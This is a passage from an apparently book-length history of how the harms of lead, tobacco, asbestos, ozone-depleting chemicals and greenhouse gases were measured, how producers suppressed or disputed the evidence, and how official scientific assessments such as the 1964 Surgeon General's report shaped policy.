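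In *Economic gains resulting from the reduction in children's exposure to lead* (2002), Grosse, Matte and colleagues estimated that average blood lead in children aged one to five fell by 15.1 micrograms per decilitre between 1976 and 1999. They combined this decline with published estimates of lead's effect on intelligence, and concluded that preschool children in the late 1990s had IQs 2.2 to 4.7 points higher than they would have had at late-1970s lead levels. The IQ difference had to be calculated because nobody could test the same children at both lead levels.

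### Smoking: case-control and cohort studies

With tobacco, researchers could still find people who had avoided the exposure, though not many. In 1950 the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a case-control study, which starts with people who have a disease and compares their past with that of similar people who do not. Interviewers asked 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals about their smoking. For each one, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and similar age who was in hospital for something else. The results for men were:

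| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer patients | 647 | 2 |
| Other patients | 622 | 27 |

A table like this cannot give a smoker's risk of lung cancer, because Doll and Hill decided how many patients of each kind to include. It can give an odds ratio. The odds that a lung cancer patient smoked were 647 to 2, or 323.5. For the other patients they were 622 to 27, or about 23. Dividing the first by the second gives:

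(647 × 27) / (622 × 2) ≈ 14

If Doll and Hill had interviewed ten times as many patients without lung cancer, both numbers in the bottom row would have been about ten times as large and the odds ratio would have stayed the same. Because lung cancer is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so the table suggests that smokers were about 14 times as likely as non-smokers to get the disease.

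The figure of 14 is imprecise because it depends on only two non-smokers with cancer. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated by the standard method, runs from about 3 to 59. The problem was similar to Kehoe's, because 96% of the men in the control group smoked, which left few non-smokers for comparison. If every man in Britain had smoked, this calculation would have been impossible.

Doll and Hill compared heavy smokers with light ones. The men who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day included 168 lung cancer patients and 84 controls, while those who smoked one to four included 33 patients and 55 controls. The odds ratio between these two groups is 3.3. The interviewers usually knew who had cancer, which might have influenced the answers they recorded. But some patients first thought to have lung cancer turned out to have something else, and their smoking habits resembled those of the controls.

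Critics could still argue that patients remembered their smoking differently or that hospital patients were unusual. Doll and Hill therefore began a cohort study, which records people's exposure first and then tracks who falls ill. In 1951 they wrote to Britain's doctors, and about 40,000 sent usable replies. By 1956, lung cancer was killing 0.07 per 1,000 non-smoking men a year and 1.66 per 1,000 of the heaviest smokers, a rate about 24 times as high. Because the doctors had described their habits before they fell ill, faulty memory could not explain the gap. The cohort study could also count deaths from other causes, such as heart disease, without researchers having to choose those causes in advance. It took longer, though, and needed tens of thousands of people to observe a few dozen lung cancer deaths.

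### Asbestos: observed and expected deaths

Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, used existing union records to study the effects of asbestos on insulation workers, whose exposure many experts thought was too light and irregular to matter. With Jacob Churg and Cuyler Hammond, he identified 632 men who had joined an insulation workers' union in the New York area before 1943, and traced what had happened to them by the end of 1962.

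The team had no separate control group. It used death rates for American men to calculate how many deaths to expect. For example, if men of a certain age die of lung cancer at a rate of 1 per 1,000 a year, then 500 such men followed for four years should suffer two deaths. Adding up these figures for every age and year gives the expected total. The 1964 paper reported:

| Cause of death | Observed | Expected | Ratio |
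|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of the lung or pleura | 45 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Cancer of the stomach, colon or rectum | 29 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Other cancers | 21 | 20.5 | 1.0 |

Another 12 men died of asbestosis. Four of the 255 men who died had mesothelioma, a high number for such a rare cancer. The ratio of 1.0 for other cancers suggests that the comparison was sound, because a badly chosen one would probably have raised the ratio for every cause of death. Using national rates may even have led the team to underestimate the harm, since men fit enough for building work tend to be healthier than average.

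Smoking was the obvious alternative explanation, because Selikoff's team did not know how many of the men smoked more than the average American. But smoking alone could hardly have produced a ratio of 6.8, since most American men of that generation smoked and the national rates already included them. In 1968 the team reported on 370 insulation workers whose smoking habits it knew. Of the 283 who had smoked cigarettes, 24 had died of lung cancer, compared with about three expected from national rates. None of the other 87 had died of it, but the group was too small to show that asbestos was safe for non-smokers. The results suggested that smoking and asbestos together were especially dangerous.

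Selikoff's method depended on the union's complete records, which included men who had died or become too ill to work. A doctor who examined only the men still at work in 1962 would have missed them.

### Ozone: a prediction before the damage

Chlorofluorocarbons were too dilute in the air for ordinary instruments to detect. In the late 1950s the British scientist James Lovelock invented the electron capture detector, in which a radioactive source produces a steady electric current through a gas. Molecules that contain chlorine capture electrons, so even a trace of them weakens the current. Lovelock took a detector on a voyage from Britain towards Antarctica and back in 1971 and 1972, and found one of the chemicals all along the route, at tens of parts per trillion. The total in the atmosphere was close to all that industry had ever made, which meant that almost nothing was removing it. Lovelock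 nevertheless wrote in 1973 that the chemicals posed no conceivable hazard.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, asked where the chemicals would end up. They worked out that nothing in the lower atmosphere would destroy them, so they would drift up to the stratosphere over several decades. There, ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms (Cl), which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

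Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can react again. A single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. Molina and Rowland published this in 1974, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. For the next decade, the expected loss was hard to distinguish from natural changes between seasons and years.

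The first clear loss of ozone appeared where theory had not predicted it. British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica since the 1950s, using a ground instrument that compares the intensity of sunlight at different ultraviolet wavelengths. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. One hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

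The American satellite Nimbus 7 had been measuring ozone over the whole planet since late 1978. Its software marked values below 180 units as suspect because nobody had recorded such low values before. The software kept these values, although a popular story says it threw them away. NASA's scientists noticed a cluster of them over Antarctica in 1984 and compared them with readings from the ground station at the South Pole. The station's readings were about 300 units because of an operating error, so the scientists could not tell which instrument was wrong. They had begun preparing their results for a conference when Farman's team published. The satellite data then showed that the loss extended across an area as large as the continent.

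The satellite had far better coverage than Halley Bay, but its record began after the decline had begun. Farman's team had more than 20 years of readings from one place, so they could see that the recent springs were abnormal.

Chemists still had to explain why the loss was so much faster than Molina and Rowland had predicted. Susan Solomon and others proposed that reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds in the Antarctic stratosphere turned chlorine into forms that attack ozone. In September 1987, instruments on a high-flying research aircraft measured a sharp rise in chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above, just where ozone fell.

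### What each measurement supplied

| Work | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Patterson's ice and bones | A baseline from before industrial pollution |
| Needleman's teeth | A unit for exposure years earlier |
| The US blood survey | A time series while exposure was falling |
| Doll and Hill's hospital study | A comparison group without lung cancer |
| Selikoff's union records | A comparison with national death rates |
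| Lovelock's detector | A unit small enough for traces in the air |
| The Halley Bay readings | A time series with its own baseline |

Molina and Rowland supplied a mechanism, so others knew what to look for. Several of the measurements came from work unrelated to the harm. Patterson wanted to date the Earth, the union kept its lists to manage its membership, and the British began measuring ozone at Halley Bay as part of a general study of the atmosphere. If they had waited until someone suspected chlorofluorocarbons, their record would have started in 1974 at the earliest and lacked most of the earlier readings that made the later ones look so strange.

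## How producers controlled and disputed the evidence

Most of the researchers who measured these harms did not work for the companies that caused them. The companies usually had better access to the exposed workers, and some had their own evidence years earlier. Companies influenced what everyone else learned by paying for research and controlling its publication, arguing that critics had to prove a product dangerous, funding efforts to cast doubt on findings they disliked, and pressuring scientists who disagreed.

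### The first tests of leaded gasoline

After Clark's warning in 1922, an assistant surgeon general proposed that the Public Health Service run its own experiments on leaded gasoline. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and advised relying on industry data instead, as Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985). General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals, because the company expected people to distrust a private study.

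Each revision of the contract restricted the bureau further. In September 1923 it left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the bureau had to submit manuscripts to General Motors for comment and criticism. Two months later the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had just formed to sell the additive, asked for the right to approve the manuscripts, and the bureau agreed. The bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" in their internal letters in case a newspaper got hold of one.

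The bureau released its preliminary findings in October 1924, the day after a fifth worker died of poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. It called a dangerous build-up of lead in the streets "seemingly remote". *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that critics pointed out that the bureau had kept the animal cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate. Ethyl could have blocked an unfavourable report, which made a favourable one less informative, though nothing in the contract proves that the bureau falsified its results.

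### The conference of May 1925

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming invited about 100 people from industry, universities, unions and health departments to a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, about two weeks after Ethyl had suspended sales. Cumming opened by explaining that no federal law allowed the Public Health Service to restrict the additive, even if it proved harmful; only states and cities could. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) record what followed.

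Charles Kettering, Ethyl's president, explained that the additive let engines run at higher compression and so get more work out of each gallon. Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist, opened the afternoon session with an estimate based on carbon monoxide in traffic. He calculated that if cars used leaded gasoline, a person on a busy New York street would inhale about half a milligram of lead in ten hours. According to a toxicologist he cited, one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson's estimate was too high. It implies more than 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, while a federal survey of three cities in 1961 found between 1.4 and 25.

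Needleman and Gee place Henderson's prediction of slow, nearly universal poisoning at this conference, but *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* traces it to a speech he gave a month earlier.

David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, said that the day's evidence clearly showed a hazard, but that only long, careful studies of many people could show how serious it was. He said that factories could enforce precautions, but he expected garages to be more like house painting, where people worked separately and routinely ignored warnings about lead.

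Alice Hamilton, a leading American authority on industrial lead poisoning, asked how anyone could control conditions across a whole country. She knew of no trade using lead that had become entirely safe. She urged chemists to find another additive, pointing out that wartime Britain had replaced a poisonous solvent used on fighter planes after it killed 12 workers, even though the country badly needed the planes.

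Robert Kehoe, who advised Ethyl on medical questions, promised that the company would stop selling leaded gasoline at once if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. But he said nobody should discard such a valuable product on the basis of opinions. His position put the burden of proof on critics who had no money for the necessary studies. M. DeM. Touart, a hospital director who had treated poisoned workers, said instead that the fuel was under suspicion and should stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown it was safe.

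The companies had some evidence. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department reported that health officers in 11 cities knew of no illness from the fuel after 27 months of sales. Few people knew that Hayhurst was a paid consultant to Ethyl. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, replied that she had heard of only 30 medical examinations, although 20,000 filling stations sold the fuel.

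Frank Howard of Standard Oil spoke last for the companies. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of gasoline go 50% further, and said they could not let fears make them abandon it. Henderson answered that in 1922 the companies had asked him and other scientists to investigate. The scientists had offered to do so if they could work freely, and the companies had then dropped the matter.

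Two New York health experts proposed a resolution calling for an expert committee and a halt to sales until the committee reported. Howard objected strongly to the conference demanding a halt, and a colleague complained that it would force Ethyl to do what it was already doing voluntarily. The final version passed unanimously, but it merely endorsed Ethyl's temporary suspension of sales as wise. Burnham wanted the resolution to require public funding for the investigation, but Cumming promised only to do his best.

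The conference lasted one day and barely discussed alternatives to lead. Industry was not solely to blame for the short schedule. Henderson himself had asked to finish that evening because he and his colleagues were paying their own expenses.

### The 1926 committee and the next 40 years

Cumming appointed seven experts, including Edsall. Of the 252 people their investigators examined, 134 drove or serviced cars that used leaded gasoline, 57 did similar work with ordinary gasoline, and 61 worked in factories with heavier exposure to lead. The investigators found some damaged red blood cells but no obvious poisoning from the fuel. The committee cleared leaded gasoline, subject to regulation, in the US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

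Nobody in the study could have used leaded gasoline for more than about three years, and none of the subjects were children. The committee also had poor information about lead in the streets. An Ethyl laboratory test suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine, and one member used that figure to estimate the public's exposure. Kovarik points out that an engine would retain that much lead only at first, and that independent studies in the 1960s found far more lead in the air than the estimate implied.

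The members knew their evidence was limited. They asked for federal money to continue the investigation under the Surgeon General, and the US Public Health Service printed this request above all seven signatures. Edsall could therefore sign without abandoning what he had said in May. But Ethyl could resume sales immediately, without waiting for the follow-up to be funded.

The government's safeguards were also voluntary. *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation* offered rules for individual states to adopt. The Public Health Service recommended a maximum of three cubic centimetres of additive per gallon, and Ethyl agreed, which removed most of the pressure for a binding limit.

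General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl gave $130,000 to set up a laboratory in Cincinnati under Kehoe, which became doctors' main source of information on low exposures to lead. Kehoe gave volunteers measured doses of lead and concluded that adults with less than 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood would show no symptoms. Officials had no competing data, so they used his threshold. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission barred a competitor from calling leaded gasoline dangerous. When Ethyl asked to put more lead in gasoline in the late 1950s, a new federal committee agreed, although it regretted that the Public Health Service had never carried out the studies recommended in 1926.

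### Asbestos findings that belonged to the sponsors

In letters that lawyers later obtained for lawsuits, asbestos company officials explicitly discussed keeping asbestosis quiet. In 1935 the editor of a trade magazine asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, whether the magazine could now print something about the disease. Simpson told Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at the larger firm Johns-Manville, that the less said about asbestos the better. Brown agreed that asbestosis should get "the minimum of publicity".

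The companies also influenced scientific papers. Anthony Lanza, a doctor at the insurer Metropolitan Life, found asbestosis in about half of the 126 workers he examined. Before he published the results in 1935, company lawyers read the proofs and asked him to make the disease sound milder. He accepted some of their changes.

In 1936 a group of asbestos companies paid Leroy Gardner, who ran the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, to study the effects of asbestos dust on animals. Under the agreement, the sponsors owned the results and decided whether to publish them. Gardner told them in 1943 that 9 of 11 mice that inhaled long asbestos fibres had developed lung tumours. He cautioned that the mice might have come from a strain prone to tumours and that he lacked proper controls. He applied for public money to repeat the experiment but did not get it. He died in 1946. The sponsors then had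 the laboratory remove its findings on cancer from the paper it published in 1951.

Gardner's result in 11 mice could not prove that asbestos caused cancer in people, but it gave other laboratories a good reason to investigate. The companies kept those laboratories from testing the result by withholding it.

The British asbestos company Turner & Newall tried to stop Richard Doll from publishing his study of its workers, but he was not its employee and went ahead in 1955. He had counted 11 deaths from lung cancer among 113 men with at least 20 years in dusty jobs, compared with 0.8 expected.

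### Tobacco and the production of doubt

American cigarette companies could not control the research on smoking because universities and governments were already doing it. Doll and Hill had linked smoking to lung cancer in people a few years before Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported, in late 1953, that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice caused tumours. That December, the heads of the leading companies met at a New York hotel and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

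On 4 January 1954, most of the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised money for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a prominent geneticist who emphasised inherited susceptibility to cancer. The committee and its successor funded genuine scientists for more than 40 years, but much of their work concerned the general biology of cancer and could not have settled whether cigarettes caused it. The companies could still cite the grants as evidence that the question was open.

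Some people in the industry had already reached a different conclusion. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the literature in 1953 and found that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three British industry scientists who toured American laboratories in 1958 reported that nearly everyone they met, including company scientists, accepted that smoking caused the disease.

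The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", since doubt was the best way to compete with the facts the public already believed and to establish a controversy. The Surgeon General had accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer five years earlier. The companies no longer needed to persuade scientists, as long as smokers and legislators thought scientists still disagreed.

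### Exxon's projections

Exxon, the American oil company, began studying the greenhouse effect in the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. They judged 63% to 83% of the projections accurate, depending on the test. On average, the projections implied warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which was close to the observed rate.

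The company's public statements were different. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than 20 years before. Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that about 80% of the company's internal documents that took a position accepted human-caused warming, compared with 12% of its newspaper advertorials. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public.

This case differs from that of Gardner's mice because Exxon was not hiding a unique discovery. Its scientists published many papers in journals, some of the projections came from outside researchers, and academic models gave similar results. The comparison is stronger evidence that the company had good reason to believe the public science than that it knew something governments could not.

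### Pressure on critics

Clair Patterson said people from Ethyl visited him after his 1965 paper and offered research money in the hope of favourable results. He refused. The Public Health Service then declined to renew a long-standing contract with him, and the American Petroleum Institute ended another. According to Needleman and Gee, members of Caltech's board also asked his department's chairman to dismiss him.

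Much of this account comes from Patterson, and contracts end for many reasons. But two funders dropped him soon after he attacked an industry that one of them represented, and Henderson had lost contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil in similar circumstances 40 years earlier. The pressure did not silence Patterson, who kept his job, found other money and produced his best evidence on lead after 1965. It may have worked better on less established scientists, who could avoid trouble by choosing another subject.

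### How much of the delay came from deception?

Honest mistakes, some of them by the critics, also slowed the recognition of lead's dangers. Kehoe told the 1925 conference that he had found lead in ten men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody sold leaded gasoline. Joseph Aub, a Harvard lead specialist, said normal people excreted none, and Edsall concluded that Kehoe must have made a technical mistake. Kehoe was right that the lead was there, so Edsall had dismissed early evidence of how widely lead had already spread.

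Historians also disagree about how much manufacturers should have known. In *Old Paint* (2001), Peter English argued that makers of lead paint had largely followed the medical understanding of their day. English has testified for paint companies, and Rosner and Markowitz have testified against them, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

Scholars also disagree about whether cars needed lead at all. Rosner and Markowitz wrote that the additive made the modern automobile possible. Kovarik objects that Thomas Midgley, who developed the additive for General Motors, had acknowledged in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also reduced knocking. Yet in April 1925 Midgley told chemists that lead was the only material available. Kovarik has the better evidence about what Midgley knew, but lead had an advantage, since a penny's worth treated a gallon, while alcohol had to make up 10% to 20% of the fuel.

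Talley, Kushner and Sterk (2004) argued in *Lung Cancer, Chronic Disease Epidemiology, and Medicine* that many doctors of the 1950s sincerely doubted whether statistics could prove the cause of a chronic disease. R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, suggested that the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Fisher took consulting fees from the tobacco industry, but his objection was reasonable to test. In a 1960 survey, only about a third of American doctors called smoking a major cause of lung cancer. The survey cannot show how much this was due to scientific caution, the industry's campaign or the doctors' own smoking.

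Cigarettes were also popular, addictive and heavily taxed. Britain's health minister, Iain Macleod, said privately in 1954 that the welfare state depended on smoking. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and a third still did in 1980, long after the official finding of harm in 1964 and the first warning labels. The industry's campaign can explain part of the delay before that finding, but addiction and advertising probably explain more of the slow decline in smoking afterwards.

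Asbestos also had a real use. Rachel Maines, in *Asbestos and Fire* (2005), described how engineers and building codes called for it because it protected people from fires in theatres, schools and ships. That protection helps explain why demand lasted, but it cannot justify hiding a disease from the people who had it. In 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor in Canada advised against telling workers with early asbestosis what their X-rays showed while they still felt well. The company could not plead scientific uncertainty in these cases, because the doctor had already made the diagnosis.

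Deception probably contributed least to the early delay over climate change. Governments had public warnings from their own scientists by 1979, and cutting emissions would have been expensive even if every oil company had been candid. The journalist Nathaniel Rich argued in *Losing Earth* (2019) that industry was not the main obstacle during the following decade. Organised denial grew after 1988, when governments began to consider binding limits, so his argument barely applies to the delay since then.

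Producers' control of research probably caused the longest delay in the case of lead. Even there, the companies succeeded partly because the Public Health Service had turned down a year's work in 1922 and never obtained the money its committee requested in 1926. Researchers could have produced useful evidence long before Needleman published his study of teeth in 1979. In 1943 the Boston doctors Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord reported that 19 of 20 children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning were doing badly at school. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), who drafted the 1973 American limit on lead in gasoline, stressed in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* how much regulators needed independent scientists and publicly funded studies. The federal government began paying for substantial research on lead and children only around 1970,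 nine years before Needleman's study. A programme begun in 1926 would have had cruder instruments and might have taken two or three times as long as those nine years, but it could still have finished by the 1950s.

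## Official scientific assessments and what followed them

A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General called smoking a cause of lung cancer in January 1964, but the previous Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, had already reached much the same conclusion. In 1957 he announced that the evidence increasingly pointed to heavy smoking as one cause of the disease, and in 1959 he called smoking the main factor in its increase. The American Medical Association and the cigarette companies disputed this at once, and no level of American government took serious steps against smoking. In 1963 the Food and Drug Administration decided that cigarettes did not count as hazardous under a 1960 law on dangerous household substances.

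The 1964 committee produced a scientific assessment, a formal review of the evidence that an appointed expert body writes to inform public decisions. It did no new research. An official who faces dozens of studies and a few dissenting statisticians can always wait for one more study. An assessment gives that official a single, dated conclusion to cite, from a body that opponents find hard to dismiss.

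In 2003 David Cash, William Clark and colleagues proposed three tests of whether scientific advice is likely to influence decisions. The advice has to be credible, meaning that users trust the science; relevant to a choice that someone with power is facing; and legitimate, meaning that people with a stake in the outcome think the process was fair to them. Improving one can damage another. For example, letting an industry help choose the experts may win the industry's acceptance but make other scientists suspicious.

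### How the Surgeon General's committee was chosen

In June 1961, four health organisations, including the American Cancer Society, asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking, but he declined. The new Surgeon General, Luther Terry, took up the idea, but his proposals stalled in his department until a reporter asked Kennedy about smoking at a press conference in May 1962. Kennedy joked that the stock market was in enough trouble already and promised an answer later. Two weeks later, Terry announced a committee on smoking.

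Terry invited the health organisations, several federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, to help compile a list of more than 150 candidates. According to the committee's account in *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions*, any of these organisations could veto a name without giving a reason, and they took particular care to remove people who had taken a public position on smoking. Terry then appointed ten men from those who remained.

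The industry could veto names on the list, but *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) reports that only five were removed, none at the request of the tobacco representatives. Peter Hamill, the government doctor who picked the finalists, wanted at least one industry nominee and chose two. LeMaistre and Farber served on the committee and Shopland worked for it, so all three had inside knowledge but also reason to admire its work.

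The rule against prior opinions was strict. Herman Kraybill, the committee's first executive director, lost the post before the first meeting because he had told a reporter that the evidence "definitely suggests tobacco is a health hazard". David Rutstein of Harvard Medical School complained that almost everyone who had worked on the problem had taken a stand, so the rule could exclude the best scientists. His concern was reasonable, but the committee still consulted those scientists. The rule also made it hard for the companies to call the members biased, and they later praised Terry's fairness.

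### How the committee judged causation

The members reviewed about 7,000 articles. They accepted that statistics alone could not prove that smoking caused disease, so the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health, in *Criteria for Judgment*, set out five things to consider, none of them sufficient alone:

| Criterion | Question | Evidence on lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | 28 of 29 case-control studies found more smokers among the patients |
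| Strength | How large is the difference in risk? | Male smokers died of it at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with this disease in particular? | The ratio was much higher than for other diseases |
| Timing | Does the exposure come first? | Seven cohort studies recorded men's smoking before they died |
| Coherence | Does the explanation fit other facts? | Lung cancer deaths rose after cigarette sales did |

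Specificity was the weakest of the five, because smokers also died more often of many other diseases. Strength helped to answer R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues had shown that if such a gene explained the whole difference, it would have to be more common among smokers than non-smokers by at least the same ratio as the disease. That ratio was 10.8, so a gene carried by 10% of non-smokers would have to be carried by 108% of smokers, which is impossible. A rarer gene could still explain the difference in theory, but nobody had found one, and genes could not explain why annual lung cancer deaths in the United States had grown from under 3,000 in 1930 to 41,000 in 1962.

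The committee also used evidence from autopsies. The pathologist Oscar Auerbach told a subcommittee meeting that he had found abnormal cells in smokers' airways, that these were more common in people who had smoked more, and that he had not found the most advanced changes in non-smokers.

In *Summaries and Conclusions*, the committee judged that smoking caused lung cancer in men and was the most important cause of chronic bronchitis. There was less evidence for women, but it pointed the same way. The committee did not consider the link with coronary heart disease proven, but thought it more prudent to assume that smoking was a cause than to wait for certainty.

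The committee was cautious about coronary disease, which accounted for 45% of smokers' excess deaths, compared with 16% for lung cancer. Smoking raised the coronary death rate by only 70% and the risk of lung cancer tenfold, but coronary disease was so much more common that the smaller increase killed more people. The committee also called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, a mistake that a later Surgeon General corrected in 1988.

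### What followed in the United States

Terry released the report on a Saturday to limit its effect on the stock market and get it into the Sunday papers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. In a 1962 Gallup survey, only 38% thought smoking caused lung cancer, so much of the rise probably came after the report, though the questions may not have been identical.

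The committee called for "appropriate remedial action" but left others to decide what that meant. Within days, the Federal Trade Commission proposed strong health warnings on packs and in advertisements. The assessment had put smoking on the agenda, but it had not weakened the tobacco companies' allies in Congress. In 1965, Congress replaced the proposal with a law that required a milder warning on packs and barred any requirement for warnings in advertisements until 1969. A second law, passed in 1969 and signed the next year, banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971.

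Smokers reacted faster than legislators, though many soon relapsed. Cigarette consumption fell by 15% in the three months after the report, but by only 5% over the whole year. In the long run, sales fell from 4,345 cigarettes per adult in 1963 to 759 in 2022, according to LeMaistre and colleagues' book. The share of adults who smoke fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.1% in 2025, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026).

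It is hard to say how much of this the report caused. The smoking rate fell by about 1.6% a year until 1980 and by nearly 3% a year after that. The faster decline came as governments raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in more places. WTOP's *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) credits both measures, among others, for the drop in smoking. The report gave legislators a reason to adopt such measures, but many took decades to do so.

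### The British doctors who reported first

The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for British hospital doctors, had published its own assessment in March 1962. Nine specialists had worked on it since 1959. They concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer and bronchitis and probably contributed to heart disease, which was about as far as the American committee went two years later. They also made seven recommendations to the government, including higher taxes, limits on advertising and restrictions on smoking in public places.

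The college was independent of the government, which had not asked for the report and had no duty to answer it. Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, more than five years before the United States did, so LeMaistre and colleagues' statement that the British government took no action is true only of the first few years. Britain was slower than the United States to put health warnings on packs, which it did in 1971 under a voluntary agreement. Neither country's record suggests that including or omitting recommendations made much difference.

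The British report may have had more immediate influence in Washington. Terry cited it when he asked for his own committee, and the American tobacco industry prepared for its release. An executive at Hill & Knowlton, the industry's public relations firm, boasted that British colleagues had tipped the firm off about the contents, so the Tobacco Institute had a rebuttal ready for reporters.

### Lead in Britain: accepted in half an hour

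In April 1983 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body of experts that advised the government, recommended that Britain move to lead-free petrol. Within half an hour of the report's publication, Tom King, the environment secretary, announced that the government would do so.

Earlier reviews had been much milder. In 1974 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, then with different members, had seen no immediate cause for alarm. In 1980 a government working party under Patrick Lawther concluded that most people got more lead from food than from the air, and that exhaust was usually a minor source, but it still recommended cutting the lead in petrol. The commission's *Lead in the Environment* (1983) explains that the commissioners had planned to cover lead within a wider study, but public anxiety persuaded them to report on it separately and early.

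They argued that lead was accumulating, that no harmless form of it was known in the environment, and that the gap between ordinary blood levels and plainly toxic ones was too small. They did not try to settle how many IQ points children were losing, so a minister could accept their argument without deciding which psychologist was right.

Much had also changed in the three years since Lawther reported. The government had already decided to cut the limit from 0.4 grams of lead per litre to 0.15 by the end of 1985, so refiners knew they had to change their plants. The Campaign for Lead Free Air, run by the experienced campaigner Des Wilson, had made the issue popular. In February 1982 *The Times* printed a leaked letter in which the government's chief medical officer warned that lead in petrol was probably harming many children's intelligence. Michael Rutter, a psychiatrist who had served on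 Lawther's working party, then announced he now thought lead was a cause of lower IQ. American and Japanese drivers were already using unleaded petrol, and a British general election was weeks away.

Ministers had almost certainly read the report before it came out, so half an hour is a poor measure of how fast it persuaded them. The report gave them a respectable occasion to announce a policy change that had become easy to defend. Delivering the change took much longer. European rules barred member states from setting a limit below 0.15 grams of lead per litre, so Britain first had to get them changed. Unleaded petrol went on sale in 1986, and leaded petrol remained on general sale until the end of 1999.

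### The ozone assessments

Estimates of future ozone loss changed repeatedly in the decade after Molina and Rowland's warning. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions of chlorofluorocarbons would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. It raised the estimate to about 16% in 1979 and lowered it to between 2% and 4% in 1984, as chemists revised the reaction rates in their models. British and other European reviewers were often more sceptical than the Americans, and each government could cite its own experts.

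Robert Watson, a British chemist at NASA, coordinated a three-volume ozone assessment written by about 150 scientists from several countries. NASA, the World Meteorological Organization, UNEP and other agencies published it in early 1986. The scientists reported that the two main chlorofluorocarbons had almost doubled in the atmosphere in ten years, and estimated that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually reduce ozone by about 9%. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol therefore had a shared account of the science when they argued about cuts. In September 1987 they agreed to halve chlorofluorocarbon production by 1998.

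The next assessment had an even faster effect. On 4 March 1988 the head of DuPont, the largest manufacturer of chlorofluorocarbons, told US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had already fallen over the populated northern latitudes, and that chlorofluorocarbons were at least partly responsible. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making them. The decision was much easier than it would have been in 1974 because the company was developing substitutes.

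The treaty also requires its members to review the controls at least every four years, using new scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments. After the first review, in 1990, governments agreed to end production of the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. The negotiators in 1987 could settle for a treaty that was too weak because they had arranged to review it.

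### Firmer findings and rising emissions

Climate change is a hard case for anyone who thinks that good assessments produce action. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to review published research. Hundreds of scientists write each report, and government delegates approve its summary line by line. This makes the summaries slow and cautious, but no government that approved one can easily claim that outsiders imposed it. Over 31 years the panel became much more certain that people were warming the planet:

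| Year | The panel's conclusion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Warming so far could be largely natural | None given |
| 1995 | There is a discernible human influence | None given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming | Above 66% |
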